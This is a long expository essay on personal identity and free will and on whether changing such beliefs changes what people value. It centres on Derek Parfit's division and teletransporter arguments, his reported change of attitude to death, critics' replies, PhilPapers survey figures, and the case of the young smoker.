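# How beliefs about personal identity and free will change what people value

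## Beliefs about persons and free will, and the values that rest on them

Philosophers who work on personal identity ask what a person is, and what makes someone the same person as a child in an old photograph. Philosophers who work on free will ask whether people control their choices in the way they would need to in order to deserve praise or blame. Both questions belong to metaphysics, the study of what exists and what it is like, and can be studied without asking how to live. But most people care about their own future in a way that they don't care about a stranger's, and most want wrongdoers to get what they deserve. Those attitudes seem to assume something about persons and about choice, so a change in someone's metaphysical beliefs might change what they value. Some people report that it did, while others accept the same metaphysics and report no change.

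### How a value can rest on a belief

Suppose a man prays in front of a splinter of bone that his family has always believed came from a saint's hand. Then a laboratory dates the bone and finds it four hundred years too young. He revered the bone because he revered the saint and believed the bone was the saint's. The bone has not changed, but without that belief, his reverence for the saint no longer gives him a reason to revere the bone.

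He can now do one of three things. He can *drop* the value, put the bone away and think no more about it. He can *transfer* his reverence to something the new facts don't undermine, such as a relic with better evidence of authenticity or the generations of his family who prayed in front of the box. Or he can *keep* the value and revere the bone exactly as before.

Suppose a man reveres a bone as a saint's relic, and a laboratory shows that it isn't one. Whether he is mistaken to go on revering it depends on why he revered it. If his only reason was the saint, he is treating the bone as something he knows it isn't. But if half the reason he loved it was that his grandmother gave it to him on her deathbed, the test leaves that reason intact, and with it a good part of his attachment. People often don't know how much of an attachment depends on a belief until they lose the belief.

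People can easily confuse two questions about the man: whether the new belief gives him a reason to change what he values, and whether accepting it actually changes what he values. Arguments can answer the first, but the second is about his psychology, so only observation can answer it. He may agree that the bone is worthless and still feel a shiver when he opens the box. His brother, who admired only the silverwork, may lose interest in the box after the report, although the report gave him no reason to.

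Even when the value does change, it may not have changed for that reason. The news might have made the man so miserable that he lost interest in everything, including relics. Or he might have tired of praying years ago and welcomed an excuse to stop. His own account of the change is some evidence, but not strong evidence, because he can't observe what he would have valued without the laboratory's news.

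The man in this story was wrong about one bone, and his world still contains saints and their relics. If he stopped believing that anyone was ever holy, he would have nothing left to revere. An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things that exist according to its model of the world. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goals refer to things that its new model no longer contains. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view of the world. The term also covers artificial agents that replace their models. Giving up belief in a persisting self, or in a will that escapes causation, looks more like losing faith than like learning that the bone was misdated, since it affects every person and every choice at once.

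### Persons through time

When an adult points to a child in an old class photograph and says "that's me", philosophers want to know what makes the claim true. The claim is about *numerical* identity, which concerns whether the child and the adult are one thing or two. Everyday talk blurs this. When friends say that a man has been a different person since his stroke, they mean that he has changed a great deal, and he can only have changed if he existed both before and after it.

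The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a few kinds of view about what it takes for a person to persist over time. On psychological views, you are whichever future being inherits your memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for thought in the right way. On physical views, you are whichever future being has your body or is the same living organism. Anticriterialists deny that anyone can state informative conditions of either sort.

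A different division matters more for what people value. *Reductionism* about persons is the view that a person's existence over time consists only in a brain, a body and connected mental events. Reductionists think that persons are like choirs in this respect. Over fifty years, every singer in a choir may be replaced. Someone who knows the full history of the choir's members, name and music knows all there is to know about whether it is still the same choir. If that history leaves the matter unclear, there is no hidden fact left to discover.

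Non-reductionists believe that being the same person involves a *further fact*, a deep fact beyond physical and mental connections. The usual test case is an imaginary teletransporter that records the state of every cell in a woman's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Suppose she understands all this but still asks whether the duplicate will be her, or whether she will be dead and someone just like her will walk out. If she thinks there must be a true answer that none of these details settle, she believes in a further fact. One such fact would be whether her soul moved to the new body. A reductionist would tell her that she already knows everything that will happen, and that all that remains is to choose how to describe it.

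*Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between mental states at different times, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or carrying out in the afternoon an intention formed that morning. It comes in degrees, and a person has far more of it with last week's self than with the self of thirty years ago. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old man may remember nothing of being six, but because each day of his life was strongly connected to the day before, he is psychologically continuous with the boy despite having almost no connectedness with him. Connectedness fades over decades in a way that continuity does not, so someone who cares about the future for the sake of these relations has to say which one matters.

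Several ordinary attitudes appear to depend on personal identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives examples. It seems right to hold someone responsible for a past act only if he is the one who did it. It seems right for me to have a special, self-interested concern for a future person only if he will be me. Many people also think it is fine to accept pain now for a benefit later in the same life, such as having a tooth drilled to keep it healthy, but object to hurting one person to give someone else a larger benefit.

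These attitudes might rest on something other than identity, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry shows. Surgeons are about to put the brain of one woman, here called Anna, into the head of another, here called Beth, and neither has any say in it. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of them pays a large sum beforehand. Both women are entirely selfish. If selfish concern follows identity, they must work out who the patient will be before they can tell which of them has a reason to pay. But some philosophers hold that Anna has a selfish reason to care about anyone who is psychologically continuous with her, whether or not that person is her. On their view she should transfer her concern to the patient, in the same sense of transfer as with the relic. According to the encyclopedia, Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have defended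 the importance of identity itself. Derek Parfit, who reported that his attitude to death changed along with his view of persons, argued against it.

Dread of future pain raises a difficulty that the relic doesn't. The man with the bone could say why he treasured it, but nobody reasons their way into dreading tomorrow's pain, and small children dread it without any theory of persons. So when someone stops believing in the further fact, it is an open question whether the dread ever rested on that belief. If it did, the new belief removes its support. If the dread came first and the belief in a further fact developed later to make sense of it, then losing the belief may leave the dread unchanged, and may not even be a reason to give it up.

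### Free will, determinism and desert

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Suppose a woman orders coffee. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world a century before her birth already ruled out her ordering tea.

Many people immediately feel that determinism leaves no room for free will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in steps. A woman orders coffee of her own free will only if she has control over what she does. She has control only if she can select among alternative courses of action, and she can do that only if she could have done otherwise. But if determinism is true, only one future is possible, and she could not have done otherwise. So if determinism is true, she did not order the coffee of her own free will.

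Anyone who defends free will has to reject some part of this argument. Believers in *libertarian free will* (unrelated to the political doctrine) accept the reasoning but deny that determinism is true of choices. They think the woman could have asked for tea even with exactly the same past and the same laws. *Compatibilists* hold that free will and responsibility can exist even if prior causes fix every choice, so they have to reject one of the steps about control or alternatives. They point to differences between actions that remain in a deterministic world. One man gives money to a charity because he thinks it does good work, and another hands over his wallet because a mugger has a knife at his throat. Both acts have prior causes, but a compatibilist can say that only the first man acted freely, because only he did what he himself judged worth doing.

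*Free will scepticism* is the view that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise in the basic sense. Some sceptics are hard determinists, who believe that determinism is true and that it rules out free will. Others think that indeterminism would not help either, because it would make action too much a matter of chance, as PhilPapers' topic page *free will skepticism* explains. If a random event in one neuron made someone order coffee instead of tea, it would not give them any control over the order. This second kind of scepticism doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

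*Basic desert* means deserving harm or benefit simply for what one did, whatever good or bad comes of giving it. A parent relies on it when he takes away a teenager's phone because she has it coming, even if that would teach her nothing, but not when he takes it only so that she will drive more carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* describes a sharper test, which Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris proposed in 2017. In the test, people come before an all-knowing judge in an afterlife, who did not necessarily create them. Would it ever be appropriate for him to reward or punish some of them more than others for what they did while they were alive? Punishment there can't deter anyone or protect the public, so anyone who answers yes believes in basic desert.

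Philosophers usually link free will to responsibility, though some reject the link. People who give up basic desert can still keep some forms of blame. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, reject some of the backward-looking parts of holding people responsible but keep forward-looking ones, such as reconciling people and improving a wrongdoer's character. This is possible because there can be more than one reason to keep blame, as with the grandmother's bone.

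### How philosophers divide

The best evidence on what professional philosophers believe comes from a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The two had run a smaller version in 2009. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are the shares of respondents who accept an answer or lean toward it. They can add up to more than 100% because some respondents endorsed more than one answer.

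| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 31.6% | 1,615 |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 25.5% | 1,575 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2%, other 13.5% | 1,758 |

No single answer on personal identity has a majority. On both the biological and psychological views, identity consists in ordinary connections of some kind, so most philosophers who hold either view are probably reductionists. Counting only respondents who chose a single answer, about 55% picked one of these two views and about 13% picked the further-fact view.

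Philosophers who share a theory can still disagree about cases, though. Roughly 705 philosophers endorsed the psychological view, but only about 555 called the teletransporter survival. So at least 150 holders of the psychological view did not say that a person survives as a perfect psychological duplicate. Some of them may think that psychological continuity must depend on a continuing brain, though defenders of such views disagree about this.

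A clear majority of philosophers hold the same position on free will, and about 11% are sceptics. But the question did not mention desert, and a compatibilist might believe in free will while doubting that anyone deserves to suffer for its own sake. So the 11% is a poor estimate of how many philosophers reject basic desert.

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey, but only 23% completed it. It included no questions from non-Western traditions, so it left out the long Buddhist literature on the self. Among people who responded in both 2009 and 2020, the share who denied free will fell from 14.8% to 9.5%, so some philosophers do change their minds about free will.

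None of this settles either dispute, since a majority of philosophers can be wrong. On the question of what we fundamentally are, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports neither a consensus nor a dominant view. Proposed answers include that we are organisms, brains, souls or bundles of mental events, and that we do not exist at all. The survey did not ask whether anyone's view of persons or free will had changed what they cared about, so a philosopher who answered "no free will" may have stopped resenting people or may resent them as much as ever.

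## Derek Parfit's argument about personal identity and his change of attitude to death

Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, thought that most people hold a false belief about themselves and that the belief makes them unhappy. In 1971, on the first page of his first philosophical article, he wrote that people who think their identity over time has a special nature are more depressed by the thought of ageing and death. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued at length that the belief is false and reported that losing it had changed how he felt about his own death.

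### Teletransportation and the Branch-Line Case

Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a set of extracts from the book, begins with an imagined trip to Mars by teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Parfit steps into a cubicle and presses a button, and the man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember Parfit's whole life and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think Parfit died in the cubicle and the man on Mars is a *Replica*, someone else who is exactly like him.

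Parfit then imagines pressing the button some years later and staying where he is, because a new scanner copies people without destroying them. He can talk to his Replica on a screen, but the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Parfit calls this the *Branch-Line Case*. His Replica tries to console him with the same thoughts Parfit had recently offered a dying friend, and Parfit finds that they don't help much. The Replica also promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book, which consoles him a little.

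The two men are clearly different people, since the Replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself. This is a problem for anyone who thought Parfit travelled to Mars on the earlier trips, because the machine on Mars did the same thing every time. The only difference is that this time the man on Earth stayed alive for a few more days.

Most people would say that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death, because soon nobody alive will be him. Parfit thought that the man's prospect was about as good as ordinary survival. The story doesn't show that Parfit was right, and he admitted that he would find his own view hard to believe if he were in the man's place. He needed to show that the question "will he be me?" matters less than it seems to.

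Some philosophers distrust this method. W. V. Quine objected that a phrase like "same person" has no logical force beyond what people's past needs have given it, so stories about unprecedented machines can't teach anyone much. Parfit replied that he used the stories to find out what people believe about themselves, and that people who hear them feel sure there must be an answer. This defends the stories well as a way to uncover beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are false. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) accepted that philosophical argument could only partly settle whether they are false, and that the rest depended on observable facts and how to interpret them.

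### The Combined Spectrum

In his 1995 essay *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit describes a range of possible operations called the *Physical Spectrum*. In each, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells, all at once, with exact duplicates. At one end of the range they replace none, and at the other they replace all of them, as the teletransporter does. Someone who thinks psychology determines identity can say that he survives every operation, since he always wakes up with the same mind.

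That answer doesn't work for the *Combined Spectrum*. In this case, the more of Parfit's cells the surgeons replace, the less the patient resembles him in body or mind, because the new cells aren't duplicates of his. At the far end of the range, they destroy him and build a Replica of Greta Garbo. This woman is clearly not Parfit, and he clearly survives if the surgeons do nothing. If "would it be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the range there is a sharp borderline where replacing a few more cells would end his existence. Parfit found that hard to believe.

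Parfit concluded that in the middle of the range the question has no answer. He also considered it *empty*, like the question about the choir whose singers have all changed, because someone could know everything that was going to happen without answering it. He thought the question was empty in ordinary life too. It does have an answer there, but the answer adds nothing to the physical and psychological facts.

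One could accept the sharp borderline and say that nobody can know where it is. Some philosophers hold that there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. But if the borderline exists only because of how people use a word, it would be strange for a patient to dread falling on the wrong side of it by three cells.

A better place to resist the argument is the step from "no answer in some cases" to "no further fact in any". Parfit did not think that every puzzling question is empty. Suppose an alien creature wriggles after an injury, and scientists know everything about its behaviour and its nerves. Parfit insisted that whether it is in agony or feels nothing is still a real question about two different possibilities. Someone may think that "will I feel that pain tomorrow?" is a real question in the same way. Parfit's answer was that in the surgical cases everybody already knows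 there will be a person in pain, and the only open question is whose pain to call it. He could not see what would make one answer true, other than a soul that might or might not stay with this brain. A critic can reply that being the one who feels the pain is a basic fact that doesn't consist in anything else. Each side is then relying on something the other doesn't find obvious.

### Division

Parfit's strongest argument starts from real patients. To treat a few people with severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the fibres that join the upper hemispheres of the brain. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests that followed, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and reads the question "How many colours can you see?" He writes "only one" with both hands. When he is asked which colour, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. The patient seems to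 have two streams of consciousness, neither aware of what the other sees.

Parfit then imagined that he could split his mind into two streams of consciousness by raising an eyebrow. He does this for ten minutes during a physics exam, works out a different calculation with each hand, then reunites his mind and remembers doing both. It would be odd to say that two new people existed for ten minutes. But if he was one person throughout, the experiences in both streams were his, so their being his can't explain what united the experiences within each stream. We therefore don't need an owner, such as a soul, to explain the unity of a stream of consciousness.

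The case that matters most for survival, which Parfit called *My Division*, came from the philosopher David Wiggins. Parfit wrote that he took up philosophy almost entirely because this case enthralled him. He is one of three identical triplets. An accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains. He argued as follows:

1. He would survive if surgeons put his whole brain into one brother's body.
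2. People have survived strokes and injuries that put one hemisphere out of action, so he could survive with half a brain.
3. Therefore he would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other half.
4. Suppose that instead they transplant both halves, one into each brother. Two people wake up, each with his character and his apparent memories. His relation to each of them is the one that counted as survival when the other half was destroyed.
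5. He can't be both of them, because they are two people and he is one. Nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.
6. So neither of them is him, and yet his relation to each still contains everything that he had reason to want from survival. Identity is therefore not what matters.

If half of Parfit's brain is transplanted into his brother Jack's body and the other half is destroyed, Parfit wakes up in Jack's body. If the other half is also successfully transplanted into another body, Parfit does not wake up at all, although nothing about the man in Jack's body is different. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. He compared someone who dreads division to a patient who hears of a drug that would double his remaining years and thinks that taking it would kill him. In division, the extra years run at the same time instead of one after another.

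Parfit thought division, in which one person becomes two, might be somewhat worse than ordinary survival, because both resulting people would want to write the same book and would love the same woman. It might also be better, since one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher. But he thought it irrational to fear division as one fears death. On his account, what matters is *relation R*, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Someone who accepts this no longer cares about being the same person as somebody in the future, but about standing in relation R to them.

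### Where a critic can stop

Someone who believes in souls can deny that the two men have an equal claim. The soul may go to one of them at random, and then Parfit is that one. Parfit thought that a view like this might have been true. But each man would remember being Parfit and feel sure that he had survived, so even the real Parfit could not trust his own conviction. A critic who doesn't believe in souls will find it difficult to say what could favour one half, since the two are alike by stipulation. The critic can object that the division is impossible in practice. Parfit accepted that surgeons would probably never be able to divide the lower brain, but he thought that this obstacle was merely technical. One stream of consciousness becoming two might have been impossible in principle, but it has already happened in the epilepsy patients.

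David Lewis, an American philosopher, proposed instead that two people shared Parfit's body all along, as two roads may share a stretch before a fork. On this view nobody ceases to exist in the operation, so it doesn't separate identity from what matters. Parfit called the proposal elegant and ingenious but rejected it. One problem is that the number of people in a hospital bed on Monday depends on whether the surgeons operate on Tuesday. It also isn't clear that the proposal preserves the importance of identity. Suppose that one of the two men dies an hour after the operation and the other lives for forty years. Beforehand, they shared a brain and both hoped for a long life. If the man who dies early should have taken comfort in the other's forty years, he should have taken comfort in someone else's survival, as Parfit concluded. If not, the operation was a disaster for him, and he had no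 way of knowing that beforehand.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, not on what happens to anyone else, and that something as important as identity can't depend on a trivial fact. Parfit agreed that both demands are plausible, but argued that no plausible account of identity meets them, because of cases like the dropped half-brain. Relation R does meet them, because it holds between Parfit and the man in Jack's body whatever happens to the other half of Parfit's brain.

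But what matters in survival may not depend only on the relation between two people. A collector who owns the only print of an engraving loses something when a second one is found, even though her own print hasn't changed. Similarly, if people value being the only one who carries on their life, duplication can take away something they value. Parfit could reply that this makes division disappointing but not equivalent to death. I think most people would agree once they imagined the case in detail, but that is a judgement about what they value, not a proof.

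Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton, attacked a different argument for the same conclusion. Parfit reasoned that if being the same person just consists in certain physical and psychological facts, then only those facts can matter in themselves. Johnston answered that the lower-level facts may matter because of what they constitute. He added that if nothing can matter unless its parts do, then nothing matters at all, since everything consists of particles and no particle matters. Parfit replied that he meant a closer relation than the one between people and particles. Anyone who understands the word "person" and knows all the facts about brains, memories and intentions can work out who is who, whereas nobody could work out the facts about a person from physics and a knowledge of the language.

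Even if the argument from division succeeds, it doesn't show that teletransportation is as good as ordinary survival. Each man who wakes up after the division has half of Parfit's living brain, but the Replica on Mars has none of it, so someone can agree that identity isn't what matters and still think that a continuing brain is. Parfit replied with another pair of operations. In one, surgeons replace his brain in a hundred stages, each time swapping a part for its duplicate. In the other, they take out all the parts before putting in any duplicates. Both operations leave the same new cells in the same places, yet on a view that requires the same brain to continue, he survives the first and dies in the second. Parfit could not believe that the order of the surgeons' work matters so much.

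### The glass tunnel

The best-known account of how the argument affected Parfit is a short passage in *Reasons and Persons*. *Remembering Derek Parfit*, a memoir by Srinivasan, a philosopher he advised at All Souls, quotes it in full. Parfit writes that while he held his old view, he felt imprisoned in himself. His life seemed like a glass tunnel through which he moved faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared, and he found himself living "in the open air". He still saw a difference between his life and other people's, but a smaller one. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

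Parfit's argument supports some of these changes better than others. It gives him a reason to care about his Replica, or about both people who would exist after his division, because relation R connects him with them but not with a stranger. He could still reason that if the difference between his life and other people's is less deep than he had thought, he has less reason to favour himself, so other people's claims weigh more by comparison. That is a reason to care less about himself, but he might not care more about anyone else.

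Parfit also had to assume that facts can give people reasons to care or not to care. In an interview with the philosophy magazine *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) rejected the view, usually attributed to David Hume, that people can care about anything without making a mistake. He saw that if Hume were right, metaphysics could not matter in the way Parfit thought it did. A Humean could accept every step of Parfit's argument about division and still dread death without being irrational.

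The passage is sincere but limited evidence of a psychological effect. In 1971 Parfit had predicted that the old belief makes people more depressed about death, and in 1984 he published his report that losing it had helped him. He expected the change and welcomed it. His conduct fits what he said about other people. *Derek Parfit*, Dancy's 2020 memoir for the British Academy, describes him sending colleagues comments longer than their papers, and teaching in America partly so that he could give more to charity. But his broadly utilitarian moral views would have led him to act this way even if he had believed in souls.

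### Does death disappear?

Parfit's consolation about death depends on describing it differently. In *Reasons and Persons*, as retold in MacFarquhar's 2011 *New Yorker* profile *How To Be Good*, he observed that after he dies, some people will remember him, and others may be influenced by his writing or act on his advice. He held that this is all there is to the fact that nobody living will be him, and that once he had seen this, his death seemed "less bad". In 1995 he went further, arguing that his being dead is only the fact that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will have direct causal links to this brain or certain connections with these present experiences. Described this way, he wrote, his death "seems to disappear".

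Parfit's redescription leaves out the word "death", but that is weak evidence that anything bad has gone. If a town's only library burned down on Tuesday, someone could say that nobody in the town will read marks on certain sheets of paper after that day. Leaving out the word "library" would not make the town's readers any better off.

Parfit said that when one fact just consists in others, we should ask whether those other facts matter in themselves. His example was a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. If the heartbeat does no good to anyone, calling the patient "alive" doesn't make it matter. We can apply the same test to death, which consists in there being no more experiences connected with the ones a person is having now. By Parfit's argument about division, the loss of those connections must matter, because they are what he said matters in survival.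 He told people who fear division that they were confusing two with zero, since division leaves two future people with these connections and ordinary death leaves none.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel held that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought. Parfit's redescription of death leaves this out. A woman who dies at forty misses decades of music and of her children's company, whether or not she ever had a soul.

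A defender of Parfit can say that the redescription was meant to correct the picture of death as the end of some inner thing, not to deal with this loss. Someone frightened by that picture has a reason to be less frightened. In 1987 Parfit drew a similar line between *derivative* concern, such as wanting to live in order to finish a book or protect a family, and *direct* concern, the dread of one's own pain and death. Reductionism leaves derivative concern alone, but he thought it might weaken direct concern. He argued that survival never involved the special relation people imagine, so what they fear will be missing after death has always been missing.

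Parfit's claim that ordinary survival is no better than having a Replica doesn't settle how much either is worth. Ordinary survival may be worth less than people think, in which case death takes less away. Or having a Replica may be worth as much as people think ordinary survival is, in which case death without a Replica takes away as much as ever. Parfit used the comparison to raise the value of having a Replica in the Branch-Line Case, and to lower the value of surviving in his 1987 account of dread.

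Parfit's argument is stronger when applied to distant death. Velleman's *So It Goes* quotes him as saying that the fear "not of near but of distant death" is not wholly natural. Because psychological connectedness fades over time, a woman of thirty is only loosely connected with herself at ninety, so relation R gives her less reason to mind dying at that age. It also gives her less reason to save for old age. But she is very closely connected with herself next week. Reductionism therefore has a good deal to offer someone troubled by the thought of dying eventually, but very little to offer someone who has just learned that they may die soon.

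### Believing it at three in the morning

Parfit doubted that anyone can hold his view of personal identity steadily. Nagel had once claimed that believing it is psychologically impossible, while the Buddha, as Parfit reported, thought it possible but very hard. Parfit largely agreed with the Buddha. After going over his arguments, he could believe the view at the reflective or intellectual level, and he thought his remaining doubts and fears were irrational.

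In 1987 Parfit wrote that his belief in the further fact came back when he forgot the arguments, and that convincing himself again "for a while" stunned his direct concern for his own future. This is a more modest claim than the passage about the tunnel, which implies a lasting change. By 1995 he was writing that this kind of concern *may* weaken once people accept reductionism, and that even then they may go on thinking and feeling as if it were false. He compared this with a fear that someone knows to be groundless.

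Parfit thought his remaining dread of death rested on a false belief that his arguments didn't reach. But the dread may never have rested on a belief, and the arguments may have relieved it by occupying him, as a walk or a good film does. Both explanations predict that the relief would wear off, so we can't tell from his own report which is right.

Other people's memories don't settle whether Parfit became less afraid of death either. Dancy reports that Parfit found his view liberating and consoling, but attributes this claim to Parfit himself. Srinivasan writes that from Parfit's perspective the horror of death "perhaps" dissolves, and she doesn't claim to have seen him less afraid. Dancy records that Parfit died suddenly in the early morning of 2 January 2017, hours after submitting a paper, so nobody could observe how he faced a death he expected.

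Srinivasan first met Parfit as a nineteen-year-old visitor, when he signed her book and showed her round the college. When she reminded him of this over lunch five years later, he changed the subject. He was kind to her both times, but he didn't seem to think the two occasions were connected. She believed he failed to see how much the particularity of individual people matters. If he had always been like that, his argument may have suited a temperament he already had, and someone with more feeling for a shared past might get much less from it.

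### Grief

After the novelist Joyce Carol Oates lost her husband, Raymond Smith, Parfit tried to pass his consolation on to her in a letter, though he scarcely knew her. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) quotes the letter. Parfit told her that when someone he loved died, he had found it helpful to remind himself that that person was no less real for not being real now, just as people in New Zealand are no less real for not being here. Oates wrote that some people would find such a letter unfeeling or even tactless, though she thought it logical for a philosopher "whose beliefs were his deepest self".

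The letter relies on a view about time, not on reductionism, and someone who believes in souls could accept all of it. In another part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had imagined a man called Timeless, who cares about his past as much as his future. If Timeless learned that he would die tomorrow, he would have nothing to look forward to, but he could look back on his whole life and would not be greatly troubled. Parfit admitted that he, like everyone else, was fairly indifferent to pains once they were over. So his remarks about his own grief are not evidence that his view of persons helped with it.

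Wilkinson, a medical ethicist at Oxford, argues that neither view is likely to help the bereaved. His most persuasive point is that grief is a response to losing a relationship, not to how bad the death was for the person who died. A widow may be desolate after sixty years of marriage although her husband had little life left to lose, and families grieve for people whose suffering had made death welcome. Telling the widow that death is less bad for the dead than she supposed doesn't address her loss.

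He also worries that reductionism could make grief worse, because it seems to imply that the widow never really had her husband. This is unfair to Parfit, who in 1995 explicitly rejected the view, which he found in some Buddhist texts, that there are no persons. Parfit thought that persons exist in the way that nations do, without being anything separate from what makes them up, so on his view the widow did have a husband.

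Weakened attachment to other people is a harder problem. Wilkinson suggests that if caring less about one's own life makes one's own death less bad, the same approach would ease grief only by making people care less about those they love. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, asks a related question about Timeless: why would he arrange another afternoon with a friend if he can enjoy the ones they have already spent together? Parfit could answer that his own change of view brought him closer to other people. But then the view that eased his fear of death would have left him more exposed to grief when they died.

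Comparing the dead to friends who have moved to New Zealand also has problems. People miss friends who emigrate, and emigrants, unlike the dead, can write back. Wilkinson compares the dead to passengers on a space probe that is out of radio contact and moves farther away each day, while the survivor's memories fade. A widow may be able to take pleasure in the years she had with her husband, but not in a conversation they kept putting off and never had.

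He grants that such thoughts may comfort someone who already believes them, but that person already has the comfort and doesn't need the letter. He thinks the letter is likely to sound to anyone else the way "he is in a better place" sounds to an atheist at a funeral.

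## The young smoker and his older self: concern for one's own future

Derek Parfit imagined a boy who starts to smoke and hardly cares that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. Most people would call him a fool for risking so much for such small pleasures. Parfit thought that reductionists can't always say this, because it may not be irrational for the boy to care little about an old man so unlike him. He thought they should instead call the boy's choice morally wrong.

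People who call the boy a fool usually assume what Parfit called the *Self-interest Theory*. On this theory, each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and a rational person cares equally about all parts of his future. He can give less weight to a distant event because it may never happen, but not because it is distant. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, wrote that his feelings in a year should matter as much to him as his feelings in the next minute, if he could foresee them as surely. By this standard, the boy is irrational, and so is a man who puts off an operation for years knowing that the delay will make it more painful.

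### The Extreme Claim and the Moderate Claim

Some philosophers think that reductionism completely undermines this theory. The *Extreme Claim* is that if reductionism is true, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls, uses it against reductionists. If survival is only physical and psychological continuity, he argues, we ought to be indifferent whether we live or die. John Perry, a reductionist, comes close to accepting the claim. He thinks he has some reason to prevent anyone's pain, and that learning the pain will be his own gives him no further reason unless it would interfere with his present projects. On his view, a pianist with a concert on Friday would have a special reason to protect her hands until then, but no special reason to spare herself arthritis after she retires.

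The *Moderate Claim* is that relation R, the psychological connectedness and continuity that Parfit said matters in survival, gives people a reason for special concern. Parfit found this harder to defend than he had expected. He had once argued that psychological connections must matter even to someone who believes in souls, because without memories and intentions nobody could plan or even think, but he later called this a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that the connections matter to a soul that has them, as strings matter to a violinist, and still say that they are worth nothing without a soul.

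Parfit didn't think an appeal to love could settle the matter either. A mother has a reason to care specially about her son, even though no further fact makes them one person, so perhaps relation R can give her a reason to care specially about her own future. But someone who accepts the Extreme Claim will ask why she should care now about what happens to her son next year, if even he has no reason to. Her concern for him also differs in kind from her concern for herself. She may be more upset about his operation than she would be about her own, but she doesn't anticipate feeling the pain. Perhaps only a further fact could justify that anticipation.

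Parfit concluded that both claims are defensible and that he knew of no argument that refutes either. So a reductionist can reasonably think either that the boy has a strong reason to worry about his lungs or that he has no more reason to worry about them than about a stranger's.

Parfit didn't expect anyone to stop caring about their own future, whatever the arguments justify. Even after he changed his view, he was still much more concerned about his own future than about a stranger's, and he wrote that he would be greatly distressed to learn that he would be in great pain. He explained this concern by evolution. Animals that didn't care about their own futures would be more likely to die before they had offspring, so people would have this concern whether or not it was justified. That everyone has it is therefore no evidence that it is justified.

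### Discounting by connectedness

Parfit's own argument against the Self-interest Theory relies on a much weaker claim than the Extreme Claim. He had two reasons to care about his future, connectedness and continuity. But since connectedness fades over the decades, he argued that he can rationally care less about his more distant future.

Suppose the boy is fifteen, and his connectedness with himself is 0.9 for next year and 0.3 for the age of sixty-five, where 1 means that nothing about his mind has changed. (Parfit gave no figures, and nobody knows how to measure connectedness this precisely.) If the boy's concern is proportional to connectedness, a harm of 100 counts for 90 in his decision if it comes next year and 30 if it comes at sixty-five. If cigarettes give him pleasures worth 40, he will refuse them in the first case and accept them in the second. He needn't be mistaken about the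 facts, and may know that the pain at sixty-five will be just as bad when it comes.

An unbroken chain of strong connections links the boy to the old man, so continuity gives the boy as much reason to care about himself at sixty-five as about himself next year. If he gives continuity and connectedness equal weight, the harm at that age counts for 65, and the cigarettes are no longer worth it.

| When the harm of 100 comes | Connectedness | Weight if only connectedness counts | Weight if continuity counts for half |
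|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.9 | 90 | 95 |
| At sixty-five | 0.3 | 30 | 65 |

So whether the boy is irrational depends on how much weight connectedness should have, and Parfit offered no way of deciding that. He thought smoking would be irrational if the boy's discount were "too steep", but admitted that his theory needed to explain what makes a discount too steep.

Economists also discount the future, but by time. At about 2.4 per cent a year, a harm of 100 shrinks to roughly 30 over fifty years, the same as the boy's figure. In other cases the two kinds of discount give different results. Parfit pointed out that his discount would seldom make a difference over the near future, since he is almost as closely connected with himself next month as with himself tomorrow. But someone who expected a brain disease to transform her character by the spring could discount the spring heavily, though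 it is only months away. And a woman of forty whose character had long been settled might hardly discount her old age.

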